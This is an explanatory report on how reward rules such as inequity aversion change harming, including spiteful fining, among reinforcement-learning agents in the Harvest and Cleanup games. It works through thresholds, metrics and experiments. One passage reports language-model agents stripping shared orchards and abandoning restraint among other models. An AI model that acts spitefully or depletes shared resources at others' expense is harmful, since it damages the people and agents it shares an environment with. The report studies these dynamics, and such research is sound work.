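# How inequity aversion, social value orientation and reward sharing change harming between learning agents

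## Learning agents, shared resources and the power to harm

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, collects points, and gradually shifts toward whatever behavior earned it more. If the environment lets agents hurt one another, some learn to do it. Designers can influence this by changing what each agent learns from. A rule can dock an agent points for earning less than its neighbors, or for earning more, or it can give the agent a share of what they earn. Some of these rules make agents gentler, but others give an agent a reason to hurt a rival even when the harm brings it no points now or later, which looks much like spite. To see which rules have which effect, we start with the games researchers have used in their experiments.

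### Many learners at once

At each step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward, which is often zero. Its policy maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Later rewards count for less in that sum, because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ (gamma) is a number just below 1. At the common setting of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 as much as an apple now.

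When there are several agents, each one usually trains on its own experience and reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, and that no agent reasons about how its rivals will adapt. An agent fires at a rival more often if doing so has recently increased its reward.

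A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook case, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Leibo and colleagues extended the idea to games that last hundreds of steps, where cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action. An agent may defect because of greed, the gain from exploiting agents that cooperate, or fear, the loss from cooperating while others defect.

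### Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the evidence comes from two grid games. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put five agents on a two-dimensional map for episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15-square window around itself and gets 1 point for each apple it eats.

In Harvest, the probability that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 20 steps when three or more apples are nearby and 200 steps when only one is. Once agents have stripped an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. The group is better off if agents leave some apples uneaten, but an agent that leaves the last apple has no guarantee that its neighbor will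 leave it too.

Cleanup requires agents to do unrewarded work, whereas Harvest requires restraint. Apples grow in a field, but only while a separate river stays fairly clean. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 percent of the water. Apple growth slows steadily as the waste builds up and stops at saturation. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent earns any reward until one goes to the river and cleans it, which itself earns no reward.

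Agents also have different reasons to defect in the two games. In *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these and several other games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed agents trained on the group's total reward with agents trained only on their own. In an open Harvest map, one defector was enough to do severe damage, because it ate the last apple in patch after patch. The main reason to defect there is fear, because restraint is a losing policy once some agents defect. In Cleanup, they found that the reason is greed. It took at least three cleaners to get apples growing, and once enough agents were cleaning, another one did better by staying in the field.

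### Fines and time-outs

In both games, agents can also harm each other. Hughes and colleagues gave every agent a fining beam. When it hits another agent, the user loses 1 point and the agent hit loses 50. The user loses nothing for a miss. Each hit therefore destroys 51 points, equal to the reward for 51 apples, and no agent receives them.

An earlier version of Harvest, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), has a different weapon. Its time-out beam removes any agent in its path from play for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the agent hit cannot harvest during that time, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming.

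Fining a rival and putting it in time-out have very different effects on a selfish agent's own reward. A rival that loses 50 points can stay in the patch and keep eating. Unless the fine drives it away, the shooter gives up an apple's worth of reward and gains nothing. A rival in time-out can't eat, so its apples stay on the ground. If two agents share a patch and each eats an apple every five steps, removing one for 25 steps leaves five extra apples for the other, which only has to spend a few steps aiming.

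When an agent uses a time-out beam, self-interest may be the whole explanation, so the shot is weak evidence of spite. Persistent fining is harder to explain by self-interest. Fining can still benefit an agent indirectly if its targets learn to keep their distance, but if selfish learners with an unmodified reward stop fining and agents with a modified reward continue, the modification is the likely cause.

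The beam works differently from study to study, so beam counts from two papers are not comparable until one has checked what the beam does in each. The Harvest variant in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) has a 50-step time-out and no fine. In SocialJax, a hit makes the target respawn. In the Cleanup game in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the shooter loses 1 point, and the target loses 50 points and sits out 25 steps.

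### What selfish learners do

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a Harvest variant with separate apple patches. Early in training, selfish agents fired the fining beam so often that their populations had negative returns. Most of this firing was probably accidental, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and with eight actions to choose from in the Harvest variant it would fire about 125 times in an episode. The agents soon learned not to punish one another, and their returns rose.

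The selfish agents did not learn to cooperate, though. They could not consistently avoid stripping the patches, and they did not keep the river clean. In Cleanup, the selfish populations finished with an average group return of −9.9. Only the beam takes points away in that game, so agents were probably still firing it a little at the end. These agents were not quite plain learners, because McKee and colleagues built them by setting a social preference to its self-regarding extreme, which still subtracts a small amount when others earn.

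*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) provides a cleaner baseline by training agents with no social term, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. In Harvest, seven of these agents, equipped with the same fining beam, earned 211 points in total, or about 30 each. Hits must have been rare, because a single hit deducts more than that and even the lowest-scoring agent averaged 28 points. The agents did badly because they ate the apples too early, at step 46 on average in a 1,000-step episode, and had almost nothing to eat afterwards. The results in SocialJax give an idea of how much reward is lost when learners are rewarded individually. Such learners scored 67 in open Harvest and 0 in Cleanup, while learners who shared a common reward scored 420 and 970.

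Learning takes a different course with the time-out beam, and Perolat and colleagues describe three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered about, ate the apples they came across, and learned not to tag because they could detect no benefit from it. This phase resembles the fining game. The agents then became good at harvesting, and the apple supply collapsed. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the map was bare about 500 steps into an episode.

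From around episode 1,500, agents began tagging each other again. They learned that when apples are very scarce, removing a rival saves the apples it would have eaten. Tagging then spread to situations where apples were increasingly plentiful. Surprisingly, this helped the group. With several agents in time-out at any moment, fewer were eating, so the apples recovered and total harvests rose to slightly above their original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents continued to exhaust the apples. A rising harvest in a game with time-outs therefore doesn't prove that agents have learned restraint, since it may only mean that many of them are in time-out.

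Perolat and colleagues also compared what taggers and non-taggers earned late in training. A tagger earned more than a non-tagger no matter how many others tagged, so selfish agents should all end up tagging. The group's total was highest when seven agents never tagged. In another experiment, they gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It earned more than the other eleven, who generally depleted the rest of the map.

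An older game supports the same reading. In Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues designed, two agents compete for apples that return after a fixed delay, and two hits from an agent's beam remove its rival for a while. Tagging a rival this way earns no reward. Trained agents used the beam more when apples returned slowly and when removal lasted longer, as one would expect if they were removing competition. More capable selfish agents were also more aggressive. Those that gave more weight to the future tagged more, as did those with larger neural networks. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because the benefit of tagging arrives late and hitting a moving rival is hard to learn. When apples were very plentiful, even the far-sighted agents left each other alone, because one agent could not have eaten the surplus.

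The underlying problem persists in recent work. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit in Cleanup sends the target to a random spot. Beam use fell during training under every algorithm tested but settled at 50 to 100 shots per run of the game, compared with about 200 cleaning actions. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight recent large language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, into versions of both games whose hidden rules they had to discover. Every team ate all the apples in its orchard before the trial ended, and with nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as trials went on. Claude Opus 5.5 held out longest when playing with copies of itself, but it gave up on restraint when placed among other models, writing in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

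### From the points paid to the points learned from

The rewards discussed so far are extrinsic, meaning that they come from the environment. A reward transformation replaces an agent's own reward with one that also depends on the rewards of others. It changes only the reward that the learning algorithm maximizes, so the apples, the river and the beams stay the same.

McKee and colleagues describe this step using interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. People in a game face a "given matrix" of payoffs but act on an "effective matrix," which is the given matrix transformed by their own preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player scored by the other player's payoff does better to cooperate whatever the other does (3 against 0 if the other cooperates, 4 against 1 if the other defects). A player scored by its own payoff minus the other's does better to defect in both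 cases (4 against 0 if the other cooperates, 0 against −4 if the other defects).

The same arithmetic applies to the fining beam. A hit takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from its target, so the firing agent scores −1 if judged by its own points, −51 if judged by the sum of both agents' points, and +49 if judged by its lead over the target. A selfish learner would abandon the shot, but it is one of the best moves in the game for an agent judged by its lead.

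Rules that compare agents run into a difficulty in Harvest and Cleanup that the Prisoner's Dilemma does not have. There, both players get their payoffs at the same moment. In a game spread over 1,000 steps, one agent eats at step 40 and another at step 42, and on most steps nobody eats at all. A step-by-step comparison would put the first agent ahead, then nobody, then the second agent. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. The smoothed reward is a decaying running sum of an agent's rewards:

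e(t) = γ × λ × e(t−1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the agent's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ (lambda) is a second number that sets how quickly old rewards fade. In this version, each agent can also observe every other agent's smoothed reward.

If γ × λ = 0.9, for example, the smoothed reward of an agent that eats an apple every five steps eventually moves between about 1.6 and 2.4. For an agent that eats every ten steps, the range is about 0.6 to 1.5. With smoothing, the faster eater is ahead at every step, even when neither eats, so a rule that reacts to being ahead or behind receives a steady signal. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the comparison signal, its benefits for cooperation disappeared.

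The measure counts only past rewards, which distorts it. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems to be doing badly even though apples are about to grow for it. Fines distort the measure far more. A hit immediately takes 50 off the target's smoothed reward, and with the same illustrative decay about 17 of that is still missing ten steps later, while an apple is worth only 1 point. If an agent's learning signal depends on who is ahead, a single shot can determine which agent counts as ahead for dozens of steps.

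## Gratuitous, instrumental, punitive and spiteful harm

A beam shot looks the same whatever led the agent to fire it. An agent early in training fires by accident. A better-trained one may fire to get an apple its rival is about to eat, and an agent with a modified reward may fire because the rival's loss raises its own reward. Only the last of these is spite, so a count of shots can't show whether a reward transformation has made agents spiteful unless we also know what they gain from the harm.

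### Four ways that harm can pay

Some harm is a by-product of an action that is rewarding in itself. Suppose the last apple in a patch, if left alone, would lead to eight apples over the rest of the episode, shared equally among ten agents. An agent that leaves the apple can expect 0.8 apples, while an agent that eats it gets 1. Eating it leaves the group with seven fewer apples, but the agent would eat it just as readily if the others lost nothing. Perolat and colleagues cite the general rule from economics that agents keep harvesting as long as their gain exceeds their own share of the damage. When they put a single agent on a map, where it suffered all the damage itself, it learned to harvest sustainably.

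Harm is instrumental if the agent benefits from the target being out of the way. Most time-out beam shots by trained selfish agents are probably instrumental, including the tagging in Gathering.

Punitive harm is a loss that changes the target's later conduct. People who only hear of a punishment may also change what they do. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) allows for this by defining a sanction as information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. For example, an agent that was more likely to eat the last apple than leave it becomes more likely to leave it. Ordinary reinforcement learners adjust to their own rewards, so they mostly learn little when a neighbor is fined.

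A fined agent may react within the episode by moving away, or it may change over many episodes as training makes the fined behavior rarer. The shooter's learning algorithm adds up rewards only to the end of the episode, so it can credit a shot with driving a rival away but not with changing the rival's behavior in later episodes. Fines can therefore make a rival's fined behavior rarer during training, even though this is not why the shooter learned to fire.

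Harm is spiteful if the agent causing it finds the target's loss rewarding in itself. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Those conditions distinguish a general taste for harming others from vengefulness, which is aimed at those who seem to have done wrong, and from spite toward a particular group. Someone who punishes wrongdoers purely to deter them is not vengeful in this sense.

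A simple sum puts these motives side by side. For an agent that values its own reward with weight 1 and the target's with weight w, a harmful action is worth

−c + g + h − w × d

Here c is what the agent loses by acting, g is what it gains because the target is out of the way, h is what it gains because the target later behaves differently, and d is what the target loses. The agent benefits from instrumental harm through g, from punitive harm through h, and from spiteful harm through the last term, which is positive only if w is negative. By-product harm needs none of these three benefits, because the agent already gains from eating the apple.

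Gratuitous harm is harm for which g and h are both zero. It overlaps with spite, but neither implies the other. An untrained agent that hits a neighbor at random does gratuitous harm without spite. If a spiteful agent fires at a rival to remove it and then eats the rival's apples, the harm isn't gratuitous, because the agent also gains food from it. The definition is awkward for punishment that benefits only third parties, which counts as gratuitous because it brings the punisher no extrinsic reward, even if the group is better off.

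### Hard cases

If an agent hits another with a fining beam on the last step of the last episode, the hit is certainly gratuitous, because there are no more apples to take and no later conduct to change. But we can call it spiteful only if the agent could tell that time was up. The agents trained by Hughes and colleagues see a small window of the map and everyone's smoothed rewards, neither of which gives the step number. An agent that learned to fire in some situation at step 300, when firing increased its reward, may well fire in the same situation at step 1,000.

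Even an agent that is told which round is the last may not act on that information. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had small, older language models play a ten-round game in groups of four. Each round, every player had 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot, which paid each of the four players 0.4 for every token in it. In one version, the instructions explicitly identified the last round. Keeping tokens in that round could have no later consequences, but the models did not switch to keeping them. If such a model harmed another player in the last round, we could infer little about its motive, because it treats that round like any other.

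A cleaner test uses harm that can never benefit the agent causing it. In a game called Take apples, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms and gave the left one twice as many apples. The right agent could press a button that removed every apple its neighbor had not yet collected. Pressing it did not increase the right agent's own supply, and the left agent had done nothing except start with more. Selfish agents did not press the button, but agents with disadvantageous inequity aversion did. With g and h both ruled out, only the neighbor's loss can explain the pressing. This is the clearest case of spiteful harm in these experiments, although the agent gave up almost nothing by pressing, so the result doesn't show how much it would have sacrificed to harm its neighbor.

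A shot at an agent that has done nothing wrong may still be instrumental, because an innocent neighbor eats apples too. It may even be punitive by the definition used here, which describes how the harm works and doesn't imply that the target deserved it. If fines drive a careful harvester out of a patch, for example, they have changed its later conduct and the shooter gets the patch. A target's guilt doesn't reveal the shooter's motive, because a vengeful agent and an agent that punishes to deter would both shoot guilty agents.

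### How small a negative weight is enough

To find out when harm is worth doing for its own sake, set g and h to zero. The action then pays if −c − w × d is greater than zero, which means that

w < −c/d

For the fining beam, c is 1 and d is 50, so the threshold is −0.02. Fining is therefore worthwhile for an agent that values a rival's lost point at even slightly more than one fiftieth of a point of its own.

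Such an agent would seem selfish in almost every other respect. At w = −0.03, it would not give up an apple to deprive a rival of one, or even of 30. But each hit with the fining beam takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from its rival. The agent values the rival's loss at 1.5 points, so it gains the equivalent of half an apple. The large fine gives the agent a reason to keep firing, even though its preference is too weak to notice elsewhere. If the fine were only 3 points, w would have to be below about −0.33 for the agent to gain from firing.

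In this report, a spiteful agent both values a rival's loss and is willing to give up some of its own reward to cause it. An agent with a weight between −0.02 and 0 meets only the first condition. Macé and colleagues would already call it spiteful, but this report requires a weight below the −0.02 threshold.

Bad aim alone doesn't move the threshold, because a miss with the fining beam carries no charge, so missing reduces the expected charge and the expected damage by the same proportion. Time lost to shooting lowers the threshold. If each shot uses up a step worth 0.2 apples and one shot in four hits, the agent gives up 0.8 apples per hit on top of the 1-point charge, and the threshold falls to −0.036. If a rule puts a weight on the average reward of the four other agents, each of them gets only a quarter of it, so the weight on the average has to be below −0.08.

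If harm brings extrinsic reward, the threshold rises to −(c − g − h)/d and can become positive. In the earlier example of two agents sharing a patch, the target loses five apples during a 25-step time-out, and the shooter can collect them. The shooter forgoes 0.6 apples by spending perhaps three steps aiming. Ignoring regrowth, the shot is worthwhile for any w below 0.88. An agent without ill will would therefore still fire, unless it valued its rival's apples nearly as much as its own.

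All of this assumes a fixed weight. Under the rules that compare agents, the effective weight can change sign depending on which agent is ahead, so the same agent may be above the threshold at one step and below it at the next.

### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure is a count of beam actions. Leibo and colleagues divided this count by the time both agents were in play, which matters because an agent in time-out can neither fire nor be a target. The count includes misses and accidents, and the damage per hit varies from game to game. In the Harvest version in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a hit only moves the target to a random spot. Shots fell to nearly zero under all but two of the algorithms, which is some evidence of less conflict, but even a high count in such a game might involve little harm.

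Beam counts also leave out by-product harm, so an agent that strips every patch but never fires is counted as harmless. To track this harm, McKee and colleagues measured how far agents abstained from eating "endangered" apples. Sustainability, the average step at which agents collect their rewards, is a rougher measure of the same harm.

Perolat and colleagues introduced "peace," the average number of agents not in time-out. If ten agents play for 1,000 steps and there are 80 hits, each causing a 25-step time-out, the agents miss 2,000 steps and peace is 8 out of 10. Doubling the time-out would lower peace to 6 even if the number of hits stayed the same. If the beam fines agents instead of removing them, peace stays at its maximum however many fines they hand out. Peace is also a poor guide to the group's welfare. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, it fell while the harvest recovered.

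For fining beams, negative collective return is the more useful sign. If each apple is worth 1 point and each hit removes 51 points from the group's total, the number of hits equals the apples eaten minus the total return, all divided by 51. A group that eats 500 apples and ends with −10 points has made ten hits. With nine hits it would have ended with +41, so a group can fine heavily and still have a positive return. Hughes and colleagues could detect large losses to fines because they compared the return with the apple count. A negative return isn't always proof of fining, either. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, each use of the cleaning beam in Cleanup also costs 1 point, so a group could fall below zero by cleaning the river and eating too few apples.

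None of these measures shows whom the agents hit. The invented example below has two populations of ten agents. In each, five agents strip patches and five hold back. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every shot hits and causes a 25-step time-out.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Shots fired | 100 | 100 |
| Peace (out of 10) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Hits on the five agents that strip patches | 80 | 20 |
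| Hits on the five agents that hold back | 20 | 80 |
| Hits per stripping agent minus hits per restrained agent | +12 | −12 |

Populations A and B have the same beam count and peace, but A mostly hits agents that damage the commons, while B mostly hits agents that protect it. Comparing hits on the two groups of agents reveals the difference. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *Fairness over Equality* by reporting peace separately for each type of agent. High-reward and low-reward agents fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time in time-out because the low-reward agents were aiming at them.

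A gap in hits between groups doesn't show why one group is hit more. Agents that strip patches spend their time where the apples are, so they may be within range more often. Population B might be spiteful toward restrained agents, or it might be after the healthy patches they leave behind. A fair comparison would divide the hits each group received by the time its members spent within range.

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) measures targeting more directly. Ten agents play Harvest with a time-out beam, and each forms an opinion between −1 and 1 of every agent it sees. The opinion falls if the other agent eats one of the last two apples in view or fires at an agent whose reputation is not negative. It rises if the other agent stands next to one of the last two apples and leaves it. Agents keep these opinions to themselves, or share them either with agents within five squares or with everyone.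 An agent's reputation is a running average of the others' opinions of it, and its reward at each step is its apples plus its reputation.

Punishment accuracy is the share of hits that land on agents whose reputation was negative on the previous step. If the patch-stripping agents in the table have negative reputations and the restrained ones do not, population A scores 80 percent and population B 20 percent. Wu and Silva found that accuracy was highest when all agents shared opinions with one another and lowest in a baseline without reputation. All three reputation systems raised average returns above 110, compared with about 50 for the baseline late in training, and were more peaceful than the baseline.

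The most accurate system, however, had slightly lower peace than the other two and lower equality than the baseline. Wu and Silva suggest that once every agent can identify an agent with a bad reputation, that agent may suffer repeated time-outs and have little chance to recover. Accuracy is a ratio, so it can stay high while the amount of harm grows.

The measure also depends on how well reputations reflect behavior. Under another of Wu and Silva's rules, an agent that sees no apples lowers the reputation it assigns to every neighbor in view, whatever that neighbor has done. A hit on a blameless agent in an area without apples can therefore count as accurate. And if eight out of ten agents have negative reputations, firing at random would be about 80 percent accurate, so one should compare accuracy with the share of possible targets that have negative reputations.

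High accuracy is even weaker evidence of motive. Hitting an agent in good standing damages the shooter's own reputation, and thus its reward, while hitting one in bad standing does not. Wu and Silva compare hits on agents in bad standing to altruistic punishment, in which someone accepts a loss to sanction a defector, because the shooter gives up time it could have spent collecting apples. But in Harvest, the target's time-out also leaves more apples for the shooter. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have good reason to pick targets with bad reputations, since it can remove those rivals without a penalty.

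## Aversion to earning less than others

An agent averse to earning less than others has a reason to hurt them only while they earn more than it does, whereas an agent with a fixed negative weight on its rivals' rewards always has a reason to hurt them. Researchers gave learning agents this aversion hoping it would make groups cooperate. In one set of experiments on the game Harvest it did, because agents fined neighbors that ate too quickly. In a later study of the same game, groups with the aversion earned almost nothing, and one group seems to have lost about 15,000 points an episode to fines.

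### A utility function from economics

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people pay to punish free riders in some laboratory games but act selfishly in others. They proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes. If there are N players and xᵢ is the payoff of player i, that player's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

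Both sums run over all the other players j. The α (alpha) term is disadvantageous inequity aversion, a penalty for every point by which another player is ahead. The β (beta) term is advantageous inequity aversion, a penalty for every point by which the player is ahead of another. Dividing by N−1 turns the sums into averages, so the penalties don't grow just because the group is larger.

Suppose three players have 10, 16 and 4 points, and the player with 10 has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2. It is 6 points behind one player and 6 ahead of the other, so it loses 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5 for being behind and 0.2 × 6/2 = 0.6 for being ahead. Its utility is therefore 10 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 7.9. The 12-point gap between the other two players doesn't affect its utility, because it compares their scores only with its own.

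Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They also kept β between 0 and 1. They found a β of 1 implausible because someone with that value would throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead. They thought that some people enjoy being ahead, and so have a negative β, but argued that such people have almost no effect on the outcome of the games they studied.

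Fehr and Schmidt saw no reason to put an upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up 1 dollar if doing so makes a richer player lose more than (1 + α)/α dollars, and behavior in experiments suggested that some people will do this even when the richer player loses little more than a dollar. Much of their evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who turns down a low offer gives up money to hurt someone who would have ended up richer. A responder with weight α rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). Based on the offers that people reject, Fehr and Schmidt assumed the following mix of types.

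| α | Share of people | Rejects offers below | Pays 1 if a richer player loses more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | (accepts any) | (never pays) |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 3 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 2 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 1.25 |

### A negative weight on whoever is ahead

With two players, the formula can be written more simply. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the utility of a player who is behind as

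U = (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff

In a group of N, a player puts a negative weight of −α/(N−1) on the payoff of each player who earns more than it does. A player who is ahead of everyone puts no negative weight on anyone's payoff, and if β is positive, it values the payoffs of the poorer players.

Being behind also raises the weight on the player's own payoff, from 1 to 1 + α. Relative to that weight, the weight on the rival's payoff is −α/(1 + α), which corresponds to w in the previous section. This ratio approaches −1 as α grows but never reaches it. However strong the aversion, a player never gives up 1 unit of payoff to make a rival lose 1, because that leaves the gap between them unchanged.

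An agent with the fining beam, β = 0 and α = 0.5 has a utility of 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 when it has 10 points and its rival has 20. If it fires and hits, it has 9 points and the rival has −30. It is no longer behind, so no penalty applies and its utility rises to 9, even though the shot destroyed 51 points in total. The table compares this agent with a spiteful one whose weight on the rival's payoff is always −0.5.

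| | Before firing | After one hit | After two hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points (shooter, rival) | (10, 20) | (9, −30) | (8, −80) |
| Utility if averse to earning less, α = 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Utility with a fixed weight of −0.5 | 0 | 24 | 48 |

The averse agent fires once and stops. The spiteful agent keeps firing, and it would also have fired if it had started with 20 points and the rival with 10, where the averse agent would only lose a point by firing. A fine of 11 would have been enough for the averse agent, since it would have brought the rival down to 9 and given the shooter the same utility of 9. The other 39 points of damage don't change the averse agent's utility because β is zero.

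If the rival is ahead by more than the damage, a hit narrows the gap by 49 points, because the rival loses 50 and the shooter loses 1. The shooter gains 49α from the narrower gap and loses 1 from its own score, so firing is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/49, or about 0.02. This matches the earlier threshold of −0.02 for w, since −α/(1 + α) is −1/50 when α is 1/49.

When the rival's lead is smaller, firing pays only for an agent with a larger α, because a shot can't remove more than the whole gap. If the rival is ahead by g points, and g is less than 49, firing pays when α × g is more than 1. An agent with an α of 0.5 fires at anyone more than 2 points ahead, and an agent with an α of 5 fires at anyone more than 0.2 points ahead. By this reckoning, 70 percent of the people in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would use the fining beam on someone 3 points ahead. People in the punishment experiment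 that Fehr and Schmidt analyzed had much less incentive to punish, because it cost them roughly 1 for every 5 they took away.

In a larger group, hitting one leader reduces the shooter's penalty less, because the penalty is an average over everyone. The 1-point charge also puts the shooter a little further behind any other agents that are ahead. With N agents, m of them ahead besides the target, α has to exceed (N−1)/(49−m) for the hit to be worthwhile. This threshold is between 0.08 and 0.09 with five agents, and between 0.12 and 0.14 with seven.

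### Comparing agents over time

Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to games that last many steps by comparing smoothed rewards. At step t, agent i learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

where r is the extrinsic reward and e the smoothed reward. An apple counts as reward once, at the step when the agent eats it, but a gap costs the agent something at every step for as long as it lasts. The same α is therefore a much stronger motive here than in a one-shot game.

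A two-agent example shows how much stronger. γ × λ is 0.9 as before, and the rival has a steady lead of 1 point in smoothed reward, about the average lead of an agent that eats every five steps over one that eats every ten. In a one-shot game, a 1-point gap would justify a shot only if α were above 1. In the game over time, a hit puts the rival behind for 37 steps, during which the shooter incurs no penalty, and the gap takes a while longer to return to its full size. Discounted at 0.99 per step, the penalties avoided also come to about 37α, so an α of 0.03 is enough to offset the reward lost by firing. If the rival is so far ahead that a hit never closes the gap, the hit reduces the discounted penalties by about 450α, and any α above roughly 0.0022 is enough.

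Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. This α is higher than the α of the most averse type in the economists' table, and it applies at every step.

The comparison over time also affects who becomes a target. Suppose one agent strips its patch, eating ten apples in ten steps, and then has none left. Its neighbor eats one apple every ten steps and lets its own patch regrow. With the same decay, the first agent's smoothed reward peaks at about 6.5, while the neighbor's stays around 1. For the next 18 steps or so, the neighbor is behind and has a reason to fire at the first agent. After that, the first agent is behind, and for the rest of the episode it has a reason to fire at the neighbor, which still has apples. An agent with this preference has a reason to fire at whoever has done well lately, and in Harvest that agent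 may be either harming the commons or protecting it.

### Policing in Harvest

In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest experiments, agents averse to earning less did much better than selfish agents on collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Aversion to earning more brought only a small improvement. A single agent averse to earning less was enough to make the apples last in a group with four selfish agents, because it fined those that overharvested.

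The fines probably worked because they came soon after the overeating. Stripping a patch harms everyone over hundreds of steps, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting an action to such a delayed and widely shared consequence. But an agent that eats fast also gets ahead in smoothed reward, which gives an averse neighbor in range a reason to fire. The eater then loses 50 points within a few steps of overeating, which is easy to learn from.

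This fits the earlier finding that the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the comparison signal. Agents policed effectively only if the penalty for being behind reached them while others were overeating. One possible reason, suggested by the example of the stripped patch, is that the culprit may have stopped eating by the time a late penalty reaches the policing agent, and a fine then teaches the culprit nothing about what it did earlier.

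One averse agent can also be enough in Fehr and Schmidt's economic theory. They analyzed a game in which players first contribute to a common pot and can then pay to punish one another. In a group of four where punishment costs 0.2 per point of damage, one player with an α of at least 1.5 can sustain full contributions from three selfish players, provided its β is also high enough (0.6) to make it contribute. But nobody is punished in this equilibrium, because the selfish players expect the enforcer to punish them if they don't contribute.

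Selfish reinforcement learners can't respond to a threat like that until they have experienced it. They learn to hold back by being fined, and if the fines stopped, overeating would again bring them more reward, so the fining has to continue. Hughes and colleagues described the resulting cooperation as "grossly inefficient," with "huge amounts of collective resource" lost to fines. The groups still earned more than selfish ones, so the apples saved were worth more than the points destroyed, but a designer who looked only at apples eaten would badly overrate the result.

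It is less clear that the fines fell mainly on defectors. In a supplementary argument, Hughes and colleagues show that fining can make restraint worth learning if defectors are the main targets, and give two reasons to expect this. An agent that keeps away from a policing agent also leaves the apples there alone, so avoiding fines and showing restraint can be the same behavior. Policing agents also have a motive to spare each other, because a fined one might retaliate. These reasons are plausible, but Hughes and colleagues assume in their argument that defectors are the main targets.

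A smaller test with two agents did not show the benefit. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents with the same fining beam. In Harvest, pairs averse to inequity in both directions collected about 430 points per episode, against 490 for selfish pairs. The result is from one training seed, so the difference could be chance. Rewards in Harvest were also nearly equal under every method they tried, so inequity-averse agents had little to react to.

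### Why fines did not clean the river

In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues found no benefit from aversion to earning less. Part of the reason is that a fine can discourage an action without teaching the agent a better one. In Harvest, an agent that stops eating because of a fine is already cooperating. In Cleanup, an agent that leaves the apple field because of a fine must still go to the river and clean before it contributes anything. Cleaning earns no reward, and the fine doesn't make it more attractive.

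The preference also makes cleaning less appealing, because the apples a cleaner produces go mostly to agents in the field, and each apple they collect puts the cleaner further behind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 while the defector gets 4, so aversion to earning less lowers the cooperator's utility from 0 to −4α. The defector is ahead, so its utility stays at 4. The aversion therefore increases the fear of being exploited without reducing the temptation to exploit.

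Fehr and Schmidt reached a similar conclusion about people. In a public good game without punishment, a stronger aversion to earning less than others makes cooperation harder to sustain. It helps only when players can punish. Cleanup allows punishment, but the river is away from the field, so a cleaner has to stop cleaning to go and fine a free rider.

Hughes and colleagues add that policing can only start if there are defectors to police. In Harvest, agents learn greedy eating first, so an averse agent soon has targets. In Cleanup, no apples grow until somebody cleans, so the earliest success already involves some cooperation and policing never starts.

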